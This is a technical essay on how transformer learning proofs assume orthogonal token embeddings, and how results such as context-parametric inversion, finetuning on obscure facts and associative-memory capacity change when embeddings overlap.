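# Orthogonal embedding directions as an assumption in transformer theory, and where it fails in real models

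## Embeddings, attention and what orthogonality means

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, represents each piece of text as a vector and stores what it learns in matrices that multiply those vectors. Proofs about how transformers learn usually concern a much smaller transformer, often with a single layer, and many assume that the vectors for different words are orthogonal (at right angles to each other). In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) explain that this assumption is appealing because it makes the gradients, which training uses to update the weights, much easier to work out, but that it does not always match practice.

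*Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) finds that instruction finetuning, which trains a language model to follow instructions, can make the model rely less on the text in its prompt. The paper derives this effect in a one-layer transformer whose word vectors have orthogonal parts. Large models cannot satisfy this assumption exactly for their whole vocabulary, because they have more words than dimensions. Whether the proof applies to them therefore depends on how large the overlaps between word vectors are and which overlaps would break the proof.

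### Tokens as vectors

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token $t$ has an embedding $\phi(t)$, a list of $d$ numbers that training adjusts. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) describes the layout of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Its embedding table has 4,096 numbers for each of 32,000 tokens, which matches the 7-billion-parameter version.

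The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, so $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ have inner product 0.6. Dividing the inner product by the product of the vectors' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Theorists mostly give embeddings length 1, which makes the inner product equal to the cosine.

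### One attention head, three tokens

Goyal and colleagues work with prompts such as [Bangkok, Thailand, capital], in which each token has a role. Thailand is the subject (the entity the question is about), capital is the relation (the attribute requested), and Bangkok is the context token, which supplies an answer. The model has to predict the correct next token, Bangkok, from the last position, which holds "capital".

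An attention head brings information from all three tokens to that last position. Its key-query matrix $W_{KQ}$ yields a score for each token $y$ in the prompt,

$$\phi(y)^\top W_{KQ}\,\phi(r),$$

where $r$ is the relation token. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, which leaves positive weights that add up to one. Scores of 2 for Bangkok, 1 for Thailand and 0 for "capital" become attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. (Full-size transformers keep separate key and query matrices, but only their product enters the score, so theorists often merge them.)

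The value matrix $W_V$ transforms each embedding, and the head adds up the results using the attention weights $\sigma_c$, $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_r$. In the model of Goyal and colleagues, the score of a candidate answer $a$ is the inner product of that sum with the candidate's own embedding:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sigma_c\,\phi(a)^\top W_V\phi(c) + \sigma_s\,\phi(a)^\top W_V\phi(s) + \sigma_r\,\phi(a)^\top W_V\phi(r).$$

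The model can predict Bangkok in two ways. If $W_V$ maps Bangkok's embedding close to itself, the head can copy the answer from the context. If $W_V$ maps Thailand's embedding close to Bangkok's, the fact is stored in the weights and the model can answer without the context. When the context says Chiang Mai instead of Bangkok, copying gives Chiang Mai, while the stored fact still gives Bangkok. The prediction then depends heavily on the attention weights, which finetuning shifts in the proof.

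### What one training step does to other tokens

Take a single matrix $W$ between fixed input embeddings $\phi$ and fixed output embeddings $w$, and train it on one example, with input token $z$ and correct output $y$. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, computed the gradient for this setting. For one example and step size $\eta$, it gives the update

$$\Delta W = \eta\, g\,\phi(z)^\top, \qquad g = w(y) - \sum_k \hat p_k\, w(k),$$

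where $\hat p_k$ is the probability that the model currently assigns to token $k$. The vector $g$ points from the current prediction towards the right answer. The matrix $g\,\phi(z)^\top$ is an outer product, and multiplying it by any vector returns $g$, scaled by that vector's inner product with $\phi(z)$. For another token $z'$ the update therefore has the effect

$$\Delta W\,\phi(z') = \eta\,\big(\phi(z)^\top\phi(z')\big)\, g.$$

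The step affects $z'$ only through the inner product of the two embeddings. If the inner product is zero, the step does not change $z'$.

Two dimensions are enough to see this. Let Thailand have the input vector $(1, 0)$, and let Bangkok and Hanoi, the only two candidate answers, have the output vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. (Inputs and outputs use separate tables here, so Thailand and Bangkok may have the same numbers.) Start from $W = 0$, where both answers have probability one half, and take a step of size 2 on "Thailand, Bangkok". Then $g = (0.5, -0.5)$ and

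$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Thailand now yields scores of 1 for Bangkok and −1 for Hanoi, which the softmax turns into an 88% probability for Bangkok. If Vietnam has the vector $(0, 1)$, its scores are still zero. If Vietnam is $(0.6, 0.8)$, its scores are 0.6 and −0.6, and the model gives Bangkok a 77% chance of being the capital of Vietnam, even though it has never trained on Vietnam. A second step, on "Vietnam, Hanoi", corrects this but lowers the probability of Bangkok for Thailand.

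| Cosine of Thailand and Vietnam | Vietnam → Bangkok, after step one | Vietnam → Hanoi, after step two | Thailand → Bangkok, after step two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 1/64 | 50.8% | 88.1% | 87.7% |
| 0.6 | 76.9% | 86.7% | 53.9% |

At a cosine of 0.6, the model has nearly lost the first fact by the time it learns the second. At a cosine of 1/64, which is typical of random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the drop is less than half a percentage point.

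The key-query matrix behaves in the same way. Goyal and colleagues show that a training step on one example changes it by an outer product $u\,\phi(r)^\top$, where $u$ is a weighted sum of the embeddings of the prompt's three tokens. A token has a positive weight in $u$ if its value vector pushes towards the right answer more than the attention-weighted average does, and a negative weight if it pushes less. The step therefore shifts attention towards the more useful tokens. For another token $y'$ in a different prompt with the same relation, the attention score changes in proportion to $\phi(y')^\top u$, which is again a sum of inner products between embeddings.

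### Three versions of the assumption

The strictest version of the assumption gives every token its own axis. One-hot vectors do this (token 7 has a 1 in position 7 and zeros elsewhere), and any other orthonormal set, meaning vectors of length 1 at right angles, is the same arrangement after a rotation. Inner products between different tokens are exactly zero. Training on one token then doesn't change how the matrix acts on any other, so a proof can follow each token separately. But learning doesn't transfer between related tokens either, so a head that learns to attend to Bangkok gains no tendency to attend to Hanoi.

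A looser version of the assumption is that embeddings are random and only nearly orthogonal. Bietti and colleagues use Gaussian entries with variance $1/d$, which makes every length close to 1 and every inner product between different tokens roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. A weight matrix can then work as an associative memory, a sum of outer products from which the model can read each stored pair with a small error. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) lists "near-orthogonality" among its assumptions but then sets the inner products to exactly zero, so the randomness motivates the assumption but does not affect this part of the algebra. Vural and colleagues keep the nonzero inner products, and they follow training for only three gradient steps to keep the analysis manageable.

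Goyal and colleagues instead build some overlap in on purpose. Each of their subject embeddings is half shared and half private, and so is each context embedding:

$$\phi(s) = \sqrt{\tfrac12}\,\tilde s + \sqrt{\tfrac12}\,\theta_S, \qquad \phi(c) = \sqrt{\tfrac12}\,\tilde c + \sqrt{\tfrac12}\,\theta_C.$$

The shared (or "invariant") direction $\theta_S$ is common to all subjects, and $\theta_C$ is common to all contexts. The private directions $\tilde s$ and $\tilde c$ belong to single tokens. The two shared directions are assumed to be orthogonal to each other, and all private directions are assumed to be mutually orthogonal. It is also assumed that $\theta_S$ is orthogonal to every context embedding, $\theta_C$ to every subject embedding, and the relation's embedding to all subject and context embeddings. Every vector has length 1, which forces each private direction to be orthogonal to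 the shared direction for its role.

Multiplying out the brackets shows that two different subjects have cosine ½, because they share only $\theta_S$. Two different contexts also have cosine ½, and a subject and a context have cosine 0. "Orthogonal embeddings" is a slightly misleading description of this model, because tokens with the same role overlap heavily and only tokens with different roles are orthogonal. The overlap matters to the argument because half of what the head learns about attending to Bangkok now carries over to Hanoi.

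### How many directions fit

At most $d$ non-zero vectors can be mutually orthogonal in $d$ dimensions. Llama 2's embedding table has 7.8 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its full vocabulary cannot have one-hot or orthonormal embeddings. Shared directions do not remove this limit, because every subject and context still needs its own direction orthogonal to all the others. With two more directions needed for $\theta_S$ and $\theta_C$, 4,096 dimensions have room for at most 4,094 subjects and contexts together. That may be enough for the names in one dataset, but it is far fewer than the tokens in the vocabulary.

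Past $d$ vectors some overlap is unavoidable, and the Welch bound gives the minimum. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) contains a short derivation. Arrange all inner products of $n$ unit vectors in an $n \times n$ table, the Gram matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$, and at most $d$ of them are non-zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when all $d$ are equal to $n/d$, which makes it at least $n^2/d$. This sum also equals the sum of all squared entries in the table. Take away the $n$ ones on the diagonal, spread the rest over the $n(n-1)$ other entries, and the average squared cosine is at least $(n-d)/(d(n-1))$. The largest cosine cannot be below the root of that average:

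$$\max_{i \neq j} |\cos(i,j)| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}.$$

For $n = 32{,}000$ and $d = 4{,}096$, the fraction is $27{,}904 / (4{,}096 \times 31{,}999) \approx 0.000213$, so the bound is its square root, 0.0146. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, note that vectors reach the bound only if they form an equiangular tight frame, in which every pair has the same absolute cosine. The smallest nontrivial example is three vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, where the bound is ½ and all three pairs meet it.

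A larger vocabulary barely raises the floor. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) lists 128,256 tokens for Llama 3 and 200,019 for GPT-4o. With 200,019 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the floor would be 0.0155, and it cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{d} = 1/64 \approx 0.0156$ however many vectors are added.

Random vectors come surprisingly close to this on average. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved that in high dimensions the angles between random unit vectors cluster around 90 degrees in a bell curve. The cosines have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, here 0.0156, only 7% above the Welch floor. The extremes are another matter. Their result for the closest pair puts its cosine near

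$$\sqrt{\frac{4\ln n - \ln\ln n}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{41.49 - 2.34}{4{,}096}} \approx 0.098.$$

A rougher estimate gives a similar result. There are about 512 million pairs of tokens, and in a normal distribution roughly one value in 512 million lies more than six standard deviations from the mean, which here is an overlap of $6/64 \approx 0.094$. The largest overlap is therefore more than six times the lower bound, though the angle for that pair is still about 84.6 degrees.

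Random directions are not reliably near-orthogonal in low dimensions. *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* (2011) gives the exact distribution for three dimensions, where every cosine between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so half of all random pairs have an absolute cosine above 0.5. Choosing embedding directions at random therefore doesn't make them near-orthogonal in a toy transformer with very small embeddings.

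These figures describe randomly drawn vectors. Training moves embeddings away from their initial values, so how far they depart from this pattern in released models has to be measured.

### Superposition, and how small overlaps add up

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks that store more features than they have dimensions, where a feature is some property of the input that has its own direction. They call this superposition. In one of their experiments a small network had two dimensions for five features. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, it stored additional features at other angles. (Bietti and colleagues also use "superposition" for a plain sum of several embeddings, which needs no shortage of dimensions.)

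The drawback is interference, which means that when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it look slightly active too. Research on associative memories has an older name for this, crosstalk, and *Spiking representation learning for associative memories* (2024) describes it as the reason such networks struggle to store overlapping patterns. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) extends the idea from features to a network's weights. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the problem with colours. Suppose red, green and blue have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. A dark red made of only one third red then lands on the same point as a salmon pink made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue. If each colour may use at most two of the three primaries, the ambiguity disappears because the salmon pink is no longer allowed. Superposition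 works under a similar restriction, when few features are active at once.

Errors also mostly cancel in a matrix of stored facts, because their signs are random. Suppose the matrix holds 32,000 associations between random embeddings in 4,096 dimensions, each stored with strength 1. Reading out one association adds a small contribution from each of the other 31,999, scaled by its overlap on the input side and its overlap on the output side. After cancellation, the typical error in the score of a wrong answer is about 0.05, compared with a score of 1 for the right answer.

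Overlaps that all have the same sign add up instead of cancelling. Suppose 1,000 training examples have 1,000 different context tokens, and each pushes the head towards its own context token with strength 1. With one-hot embeddings, a context token that was in none of the examples receives no push. With random embeddings, it receives a push of about $\sqrt{1000}/64 \approx 0.5$, in either direction. With the shared direction of Goyal and colleagues, it receives 500, while a token that was in the examples receives 500.5, so the private directions hardly matter and a proof can follow the whole process along $\theta_C$ and $\theta_S$. Unintended overlap adds up in the same way. If all embeddings had a cosine of just 0.1 with one another, the unseen token would receive a push of 100, and so would every subject token, because an overlap common to the whole vocabulary does not distinguish contexts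 from subjects.

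## How the finetuning proof changes when the directions overlap

Goyal and colleagues prove that attention to the context rises and then falls during finetuning. In their proof, they set the cosine between different tokens to ½ if the tokens have the same role and 0 if they don't, but their formulas give the first training step for any cosines. The general version below is a calculation from these formulas, not a published result.

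### The first step with arbitrary cosines

At the start of finetuning, the model divides its attention equally between context and subject and gives none to the relation token. A training example with context $c_j$ and subject $s_j$ then contributes

$$\tfrac14\, m_j\,\big(\phi(c_j)-\phi(s_j)\big)\,\phi(r)^\top$$

to the update of the key-query matrix. The number $m_j$ measures how much more the context's value vector helps the right answer than the subject's does. It is positive for context-critical examples, which the model can answer only from their context, and negative for non-context-critical ones, where the model already knows the answer.

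Now take a context $c'$ and a subject $s'$ that appear in none of the $n$ examples. Let $w_C$ and $w_S$ be the within-role cosines for contexts and subjects, $b$ the between-role cosine, $\bar m$ the average of $m_j$ and $\eta$ the learning rate. The step changes the attention score of $c'$ by

$$\frac{\eta}{4n}\sum_j m_j\big(\phi(c')^\top\phi(c_j)-\phi(c')^\top\phi(s_j)\big)=\frac{\eta\bar m}{4}(w_C-b).$$

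The same sum for $s'$ gives $\frac{\eta\bar m}{4}(b-w_S)$. Subtracting it shows how far the context rises relative to the subject:

$$D=\frac{\eta\bar m}{4}\,(w_C+w_S-2b).$$

The two scores started equal, so the attention on the context is now $1/(1+e^{-D})$. Real cosines differ from pair to pair, but averages are enough as long as an example's overlap with the tested pair is unrelated to its $m_j$.

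For two groups of equal size and the paper's cosines, the formula gives $D=\eta\,(m_C+m_{C+S})/8$, where $m_C$ belongs to the context-critical examples and $m_{C+S}$ to the others. Goyal and colleagues get the same expression for their training examples, plus a small term of order $1/n$ that comes from each example's overlap with itself and is therefore absent for an unseen pair.

With many tokens, $w_C+w_S-2b$ is also the squared distance between the average context embedding and the average subject embedding, so it cannot be negative. Overlap spread evenly over the examples can therefore shrink or cancel the initial rise, but it can't turn the rise into a fall.

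### Four cases

The table sets $\eta\bar m=4$ and starts from an attention of 0.5 on the context.

| Embeddings | $w_C=w_S$ | $b$ | $D$ | Attention on an unseen context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Weaker roles, some overlap between them | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| One-hot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The paper's cosines, each raised by 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.73 |

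Only the one-hot row has perfect orthogonality, and nothing carries over to an unseen pair in that row. Random embeddings do hardly better. In 4,096 dimensions, with 1,000 examples, $D$ is typically around 0.002 in either direction. So the proof requires contexts to resemble each other, and subjects to resemble each other, more than contexts resemble subjects. It doesn't require tokens to be orthogonal in general.

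In the last row every pair of tokens has a large overlap, yet the result is the same as in the first row. A component common to all tokens moves the average context and the average subject by the same amount, so the distance between them doesn't change. This assumes $\bar m$ is fixed; the discussion of the value matrix below returns to that assumption. Overlap between the two shared directions, $\theta_S$ and $\theta_C$, does lower the attention. If they have cosine $\kappa$ and the rest of the paper's geometry is unchanged, then $b=\kappa/2$ and $D$ is multiplied by $1-\kappa$. At $\kappa=0.5$ the attention reaches only 0.62.

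Another result in the paper does use exact orthogonality. Goyal and colleagues show that adding pure recall examples, which have a subject and a relation but no context, raises attention along $\theta_S$ without changing it along $\theta_C$. If contexts and subjects overlap, and the relation token overlaps equally with both roles, the added examples raise context scores in proportion to $b$ and subject scores in proportion to $w_S$. Attention then still shifts towards the subject on net whenever $w_S$ is larger than $b$.

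### The later fall depends on the private directions

For the fall, the geometry matters in a different way. An example that already puts nearly all its attention on the context produces almost no gradient. In the proof, attention turns back towards the subject because the context-critical examples get closer to that point than the known ones, which then dominate the next step. The shared directions push every example equally, so they can't create this gap. It comes from each example's overlap with itself, and with general cosines its size is

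$$\frac{\eta\,(m_C-m_{C+S})(2-w_C-w_S)}{4n}.$$

The gap closes as within-role cosines approach 1 or as the dataset grows. For a vocabulary of 1,000 answers and 500 subjects, if the right answer has 10% probability given the context alone and 50% given a memorised subject, the paper's formulas give $m_C=5.07$ and $m_{C+S}=-1.65$. With ten examples and the paper's cosines, a learning rate of 7 is enough to reverse the second step, but with 1,000 examples the rate must be about 500. At that rate, $D$ is above 200, the attention on the context is indistinguishable from 1, and the fall is far too small to observe.

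For a large dataset, the proof correctly predicts a fall but gives little information about its size. It also assumes that the value matrix is frozen, whereas in actual finetuning that matrix changes too. Once it has memorised the answers to the context-critical examples, their pull towards the context weakens regardless of the private directions.

### When a tested fact resembles the wrong examples

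The formula for $D$ assumed that the tested pair overlaps equally with both groups of examples. Drop that assumption, and write $g_C$ for the value of $w_C+w_S-2b$ measured between the tested pair and the context-critical examples, and $g_K$ for its value against the known examples. For groups of equal size,

$$D=\frac{\eta}{8}\,\big(5.07\,g_C-1.65\,g_K\big).$$

This is negative once $g_K$ is more than about 3.1 times $g_C$. Context reliance (how often a model answers from the prompt when the prompt contradicts what it learned in training) then falls from the first step, with no initial rise. For example, with $g_K=1$, $g_C=0.25$ and the learning rate of about 2.3 that gave 0.73 in the table, the attention on the context drops from 0.50 to 0.47.

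The threshold depends on the sizes of the groups. If there are twice as many known examples as context-critical ones, a factor of about 1.5 is enough. The proof by Goyal and colleagues excludes this case, however, because it requires at least as many context-critical examples as known ones.

Such lopsided overlap is plausible. A test of context reliance has to use facts that the model knows, because otherwise the context has nothing to contradict. Its subjects are famous people and countries, which probably resemble the subjects of known examples more than they resemble an itinerary or a table of scores that a user has pasted in.

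Still, Goyal and colleagues did observe an initial rise in their experiments. On their questions about fictional world events, Llama 2's context reliance rose from 40% to almost 90% before it declined. If the one-layer account applies to that model, the overlap was not lopsided enough to remove the rise. They also deleted the examples that named countries or capitals, about 5% of the Alpaca finetuning dataset, and tested the model on capitals. Context reliance still rose and then fell. This is consistent with finetuning on a fact affecting much more than its closest neighbours, as it would if the embeddings shared a direction.

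### Several relations

The proof has a single relation token, whose embedding enters the update through the factor $\phi(r)^\top$. For a prompt that ends in a different relation $r'$, the whole shift is multiplied by the cosine between the two:

$$D' = \big(\phi(r)^\top\phi(r')\big)\,D.$$

If relations are orthogonal, finetuning on capitals doesn't change how the model divides its attention when the question is about authors. Training on many relations doesn't solve this. Training on one relation gave $D=1$ and an attention of 0.73 for that relation. With ten orthogonal relations that each make up a tenth of the data, each relation receives a tenth of that shift, so $D$ falls to 0.1 and the attention to 0.52. If the ten relations instead have cosine 0.5 with one another, $D$ is 0.55 and the attention is 0.63.

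Exact orthogonality between relations would therefore work against the paper's conclusion, which is about a general change in behaviour rather than a change for one kind of question. A component common to all tokens cancels between context and subject, but it raises the cosine between relations and so helps the shift spread.

In practice, the last token may not be the relation. Goyal and colleagues put each question into the finetuning dataset's template, and such templates tend to end every prompt the same way. A one-layer model would then have the same query for every question, and transfer would be complete. In a deeper model, the vector at the last position also carries information about the question, so the relevant cosine is somewhere between 0 and 1.

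One of the paper's experiments seems to show limited transfer. Goyal and colleagues added examples whose contexts contradict known facts, such as Chiang Mai as the capital of Thailand. In the one-layer model, these examples push towards the context slightly harder than ordinary context-critical ones ($m$ is 5.26 instead of 5.07, with the numbers used above). When the additions came to 10% of Alpaca, context reliance improved clearly on questions about altered biographies, which resemble the added data, but not on a task where the model must end a famous saying with the wrong word. Either near-orthogonal relations or low overlap between the contexts and subjects of the two tasks would produce this pattern, and the results don't distinguish these explanations because the experiment didn't measure cosines.

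### Tokens that change role

Paris is the context token in [Paris, France, capital] and the subject in [Seine, Paris, river]. The proof prevents a token from having both roles by dividing the vocabulary into separate sets of subjects, answers and the relation token. This division is necessary because each token has only one embedding, and the embedding of Paris would have to contain $\theta_C$ as a context and be orthogonal to $\theta_C$ as a subject.

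As a compromise, a token's embedding can contain both shared directions, but this makes $D$ smaller. Suppose Paris contains each with weight ½, and the rest of its embedding is private. A first training step on ordinary tokens raises Paris's score along $\theta_C$ and lowers it equally along $\theta_S$, so the score doesn't change. In a prompt with France as an ordinary subject, $D$ is then 0.5 instead of 1, because only the score of France changes. If every token in the vocabulary has this mixed form, within-role and between-role cosines are both ½, and $D$ is zero.

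The information about roles would then have to come from somewhere other than the embedding table. Bietti and colleagues point out that a transformer's initial vectors are sums of token and position embeddings, and that later layers add the outputs of earlier ones. In the toy prompts, position alone could supply the information, because the context always comes first. Suppose each token has a one-hot embedding, to which we add an equally long position vector that is orthogonal to the other position vectors and to all the token embeddings. After rescaling to length 1, two different contexts have cosine ½ and a context and a subject have cosine 0, exactly as in the paper, even though the token embeddings are orthogonal.

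In real prompts, the context has no fixed position and may span hundreds of tokens. A full-size model would need its earlier layers to mark which tokens belong to the context and which name the subject. If they do, the cosines that matter for $D$ are between vectors inside the network, and the argument could still hold even if the embedding table has the wrong geometry.

### Overlap in the value matrix

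To compute $\bar m$, which has so far been a given number, Goyal and colleagues assume a symmetry of the value matrix, namely that the value vectors of a prompt's context and subject give every wrong answer the same score. All context-critical examples then have the same $m$, and so do all known ones.

Uneven overlap breaks this. An unseen subject can inherit part of a memorised fact, as Vietnam did from Thailand in the earlier two-dimensional example. A wrong inherited answer makes little difference to $m$, since even at 50% confidence it only brings $m$ to 5.26, the value for a contradicted fact. A correct one matters more. A model that has memorised the language of several Latin American countries may predict Spanish for another, and $m$ falls to zero once the subject alone gives the right answer the same 10% probability as the context does. Beyond that point the example counts as known,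 so when subjects overlap, the two groups become a continuum.

How much a subject inherits also depends on what pretraining contained. According to *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026), Cabannes and colleagues analyzed a single memory matrix under gradient descent and found that token frequencies and correlations between embeddings both affect how much stored facts interfere with each other. So two subjects that are equally new to the model can begin finetuning with different values of $m$.

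Even uniform overlap reduces the right answer's lead over the other stored answers in this matrix. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) analyses a linear memory in which interference grows with the number of facts times their typical overlap. Much of that interference is the same for every stored answer, so it doesn't affect how the softmax compares them, but the lead still shrinks. If the value matrix is a sum of one outer product per fact, each with strength 1, the lead is $(1-w_S)(1-w_C)$. It is 1 for one-hot embeddings and 0.25 for the paper's cosines. Adding 0.4 to every cosine, which made no difference to $D$, reduces the lead to 0.01, and the matrix would have to store each fact 25 times as strongly to restore it to 0.25.

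## Other proofs about learning facts, with orthogonal and with random embeddings

The proof by Goyal and colleagues requires tokens with the same role to have overlapping embeddings, because otherwise what the model learns about one context would not carry over to another. Most other proofs about how transformers learn facts assume orthogonal embeddings. In some, this assumption only shortens the algebra, but in others it determines how many facts the model can hold or how many examples it needs, and the result changes when the embeddings are random.

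### Finetuning on little-known facts

An earlier proof, by Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, uses the same kind of one-layer model as the work of Goyal and colleagues, which Aditi Raghunathan also co-wrote. They asked why finetuning a language model on questions about obscure facts makes it worse at answering other questions. This happened even in synthetic experiments where every finetuning answer was correct and the model had seen all the facts during pretraining.

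Ghosal and colleagues study a prompt with two tokens, a subject $s$ and a question token $p$. The question token stands for a phrase such as "What is the capital of" and is the same for every subject. The embeddings are one-hot, so the model has as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. They define a fact's salience as the score $\phi(a)^\top W_V\phi(s)$ that the subject alone gives to the right answer $a$. Salience measures how strongly the value matrix $W_V$ stores the fact. They prove a lower bound on salience that rises with the number of times the fact occurs in pretraining.

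One finetuning step changes the key-query matrix by

$$t\,\big(\phi(p)-\phi(s)\big)\,\phi(p)^\top.$$

The number $t$ is positive when the question token's value vector helps the right answer more than the subject's does, which tends to happen with facts that the model has stored weakly. For another subject $s'$ with the same question, the step leaves the attention score of $s'$ unchanged, because its embedding is orthogonal to both $\phi(s)$ and $\phi(p)$, but raises the score of $p$ by $t$. Attention therefore moves from $s'$ to $p$, although the step did not involve $s'$. A hundred such steps with $t = 0.01$ would lower the attention on every other subject from 0.50 to 0.27.

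Orthogonality makes this proof short, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. For arbitrary vectors of length 1, the score of $s'$ relative to $p$ changes by

$$-t\,\big(1+\phi(s)^\top\phi(s')-\phi(p)^\top\phi(s)-\phi(p)^\top\phi(s')\big).$$

This is a calculation from the update above, not a published result. The bracket equals 1 for one-hot embeddings and usually lies between 0.95 and 1.05 for random ones in 4,096 dimensions. It increases when subjects overlap with each other and decreases when they overlap with the question token. Its average over many subjects cannot be negative, because that average is the squared distance between the question token and the average subject.

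The finetuning proof of Goyal and colleagues lacks this robustness because the tokens competing for attention there, the context and the subject, both change from prompt to prompt. Here one of the two competing tokens is the question token, which appears in every prompt about the same relation. The shift carries over to unseen subjects through that token, so the subjects don't have to resemble each other.

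As attention to the subject falls, the model loses weakly stored facts first. Let $\delta$ be the margin by which the question token scores its top answer above the right one. The model is sure to get a fact wrong once the subject's attention times the fact's salience falls below the question token's attention times $\delta$. With $\delta = 1$, this happens when the subject's attention is below 0.2 for a fact of salience 4, and below 0.5 for a fact of salience 1. Finetuning on obscure facts should therefore mostly damage other obscure facts.

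Ghosal and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They took questions whose answer was "USA", "soccer" or "actor", split them by the popularity of the subject, and finetuned the model separately on each half. On questions with other answers, the model reached 44.5% accuracy after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on unpopular ones. The gap was small for the most popular test questions and widened as they added less popular ones. Beyond the first few layers, the model trained on unpopular subjects also attended less to the subject. These results support the explanation, but they provide little evidence about whether the model's embeddings are orthogonal, since the predicted shift is nearly the same with or without orthogonality.

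### How many facts fit in one matrix

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, study how many pairs a $d \times d$ matrix $W$ can store when it has to map each of $N$ input tokens to its own output token. For input $x$, the model outputs the token $y$ with the highest score $u_y^\top W e_x$, where $e_x$ and $u_y$ are the input and output embeddings. With one-hot embeddings there are only $d$ possible inputs, so the matrix stores at most $d$ pairs, and nearly all of its $d^2$ entries stay at zero.

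With random embeddings the limit rises to about $d^2$ pairs, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof uses the sum of outer products $W=\sum_x u_{f(x)}e_x^\top$, where $f(x)$ is the correct output for $x$. A single gradient step on a simple loss function produces this matrix. For each input $x$ and each wrong output $y$, Nichani and colleagues compute the lead of the right answer over $y$. It has mean 1 and variance

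$$\frac{2}{d}+\frac{1}{d^2}+\frac{2(N-2)}{d^2}.$$

The variance is small as long as $N$ is well below $d^2$. The logarithmic factors appear because the lead must stay positive for all $N(N-1)$ pairs of an input and a wrong answer.

For 100,000 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.11. An error would require a deviation nine times that size, which is unlikely even among ten billion combinations. If the deviations follow a normal distribution, perfect recall ends a little below 200,000 pairs, more than 40 times the one-hot limit. When Nichani and colleagues trained such matrices instead of constructing them, the number of matrix entries needed for 99% accuracy grew in proportion to $N\log N$, consistent with this estimate.

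The theorem requires every input to have a different output, and many real facts violate this. If $K$ inputs share an answer, their embeddings all enter that answer's score with full weight. For an unrelated input, this adds an error with variance $K/d$. With 8,000 people born in the same country and $d = 4{,}096$, the standard deviation is 1.4, which exceeds the right answer's average lead of 1. In the worst case, the capacity falls back to about $d$.

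A transformer's other main component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works better when inputs share answers. Nichani and colleagues prove that an MLP with $m$ hidden units stores about $md$ pairs, again up to logarithmic factors. Their construction in effect raises each overlap between inputs to a higher power before adding up the stored pairs, so a cosine of 1/64 becomes 1/4,096 or less. In one experiment, the number of pairs the MLP could learn grew in proportion to $md$ even though all inputs shared just 32 answers.

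These capacities are close to the best possible, because storing $N$ independent choices among $M$ answers takes at least $N\log M$ bits under any encoding. Nichani and colleagues also extend the construction to a whole transformer layer, which has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and output the answer. Each attention head recognises its set of tokens from the sum of their embeddings. This set has to be smaller than $d$ by a logarithmic factor, or the accumulated overlaps would make irrelevant tokens look relevant. With enough heads to cover all subjects and relations, the layer can store a number of facts roughly proportional to its parameter count, either in the attention matrices or in the MLP. The number of facts stored by trained models also grew linearly with parameter count.

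All of these constructions keep the random embeddings fixed. Bietti and colleagues did the same in *Birth of a Transformer*, where they trained matrices inside the network but not the embeddings. Because the vectors for each token are known from the start, a researcher can read a trained matrix as a table of pairs. Nichani and colleagues give another reason for fixing the embeddings. The whole network uses them, so they cannot be tailored to a matrix that stores one set of facts.

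### Why the training theorem goes back to orthogonality

The capacity results show that a good set of weights exists. Nichani and colleagues return to orthogonal embeddings, with one dimension for every token in the vocabulary, to prove that training finds such weights. They also use linear attention, which multiplies each token's contribution by its raw score without applying a softmax.

The proof tracks two sets of numbers. For every token $z$ and answer $a$, $\phi(a)^\top W_{OV}\,\phi(z)$ measures how much $z$ contributes to the score of $a$, where $W_{OV}$ merges the value matrix with the head's output matrix. The second set, $\phi(z)^\top W_{KQ}\,\phi(\text{end})$, measures how strongly the last token of the prompt attends to $z$. With orthonormal embeddings, these numbers are the entries of the matrices after a rotation, and training can change each of them separately. With overlapping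 embeddings, a change to France's contributions would also change Spain's. With more tokens than dimensions, some combinations of contributions would be impossible.

Nichani and colleagues prove two results for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. First, the loss falls to zero from small, balanced starting weights. Second, when there are many more subjects than relations, the weights for relations grow first, because each of the $R$ relations occurs in one example out of $R$, while each of the $S$ subjects occurs in only one out of $S$. For a while, the model therefore predicts from the relation alone. When asked for the capital of France, it names a capital, but not necessarily Paris. Nichani and colleagues call this the hallucination stage.

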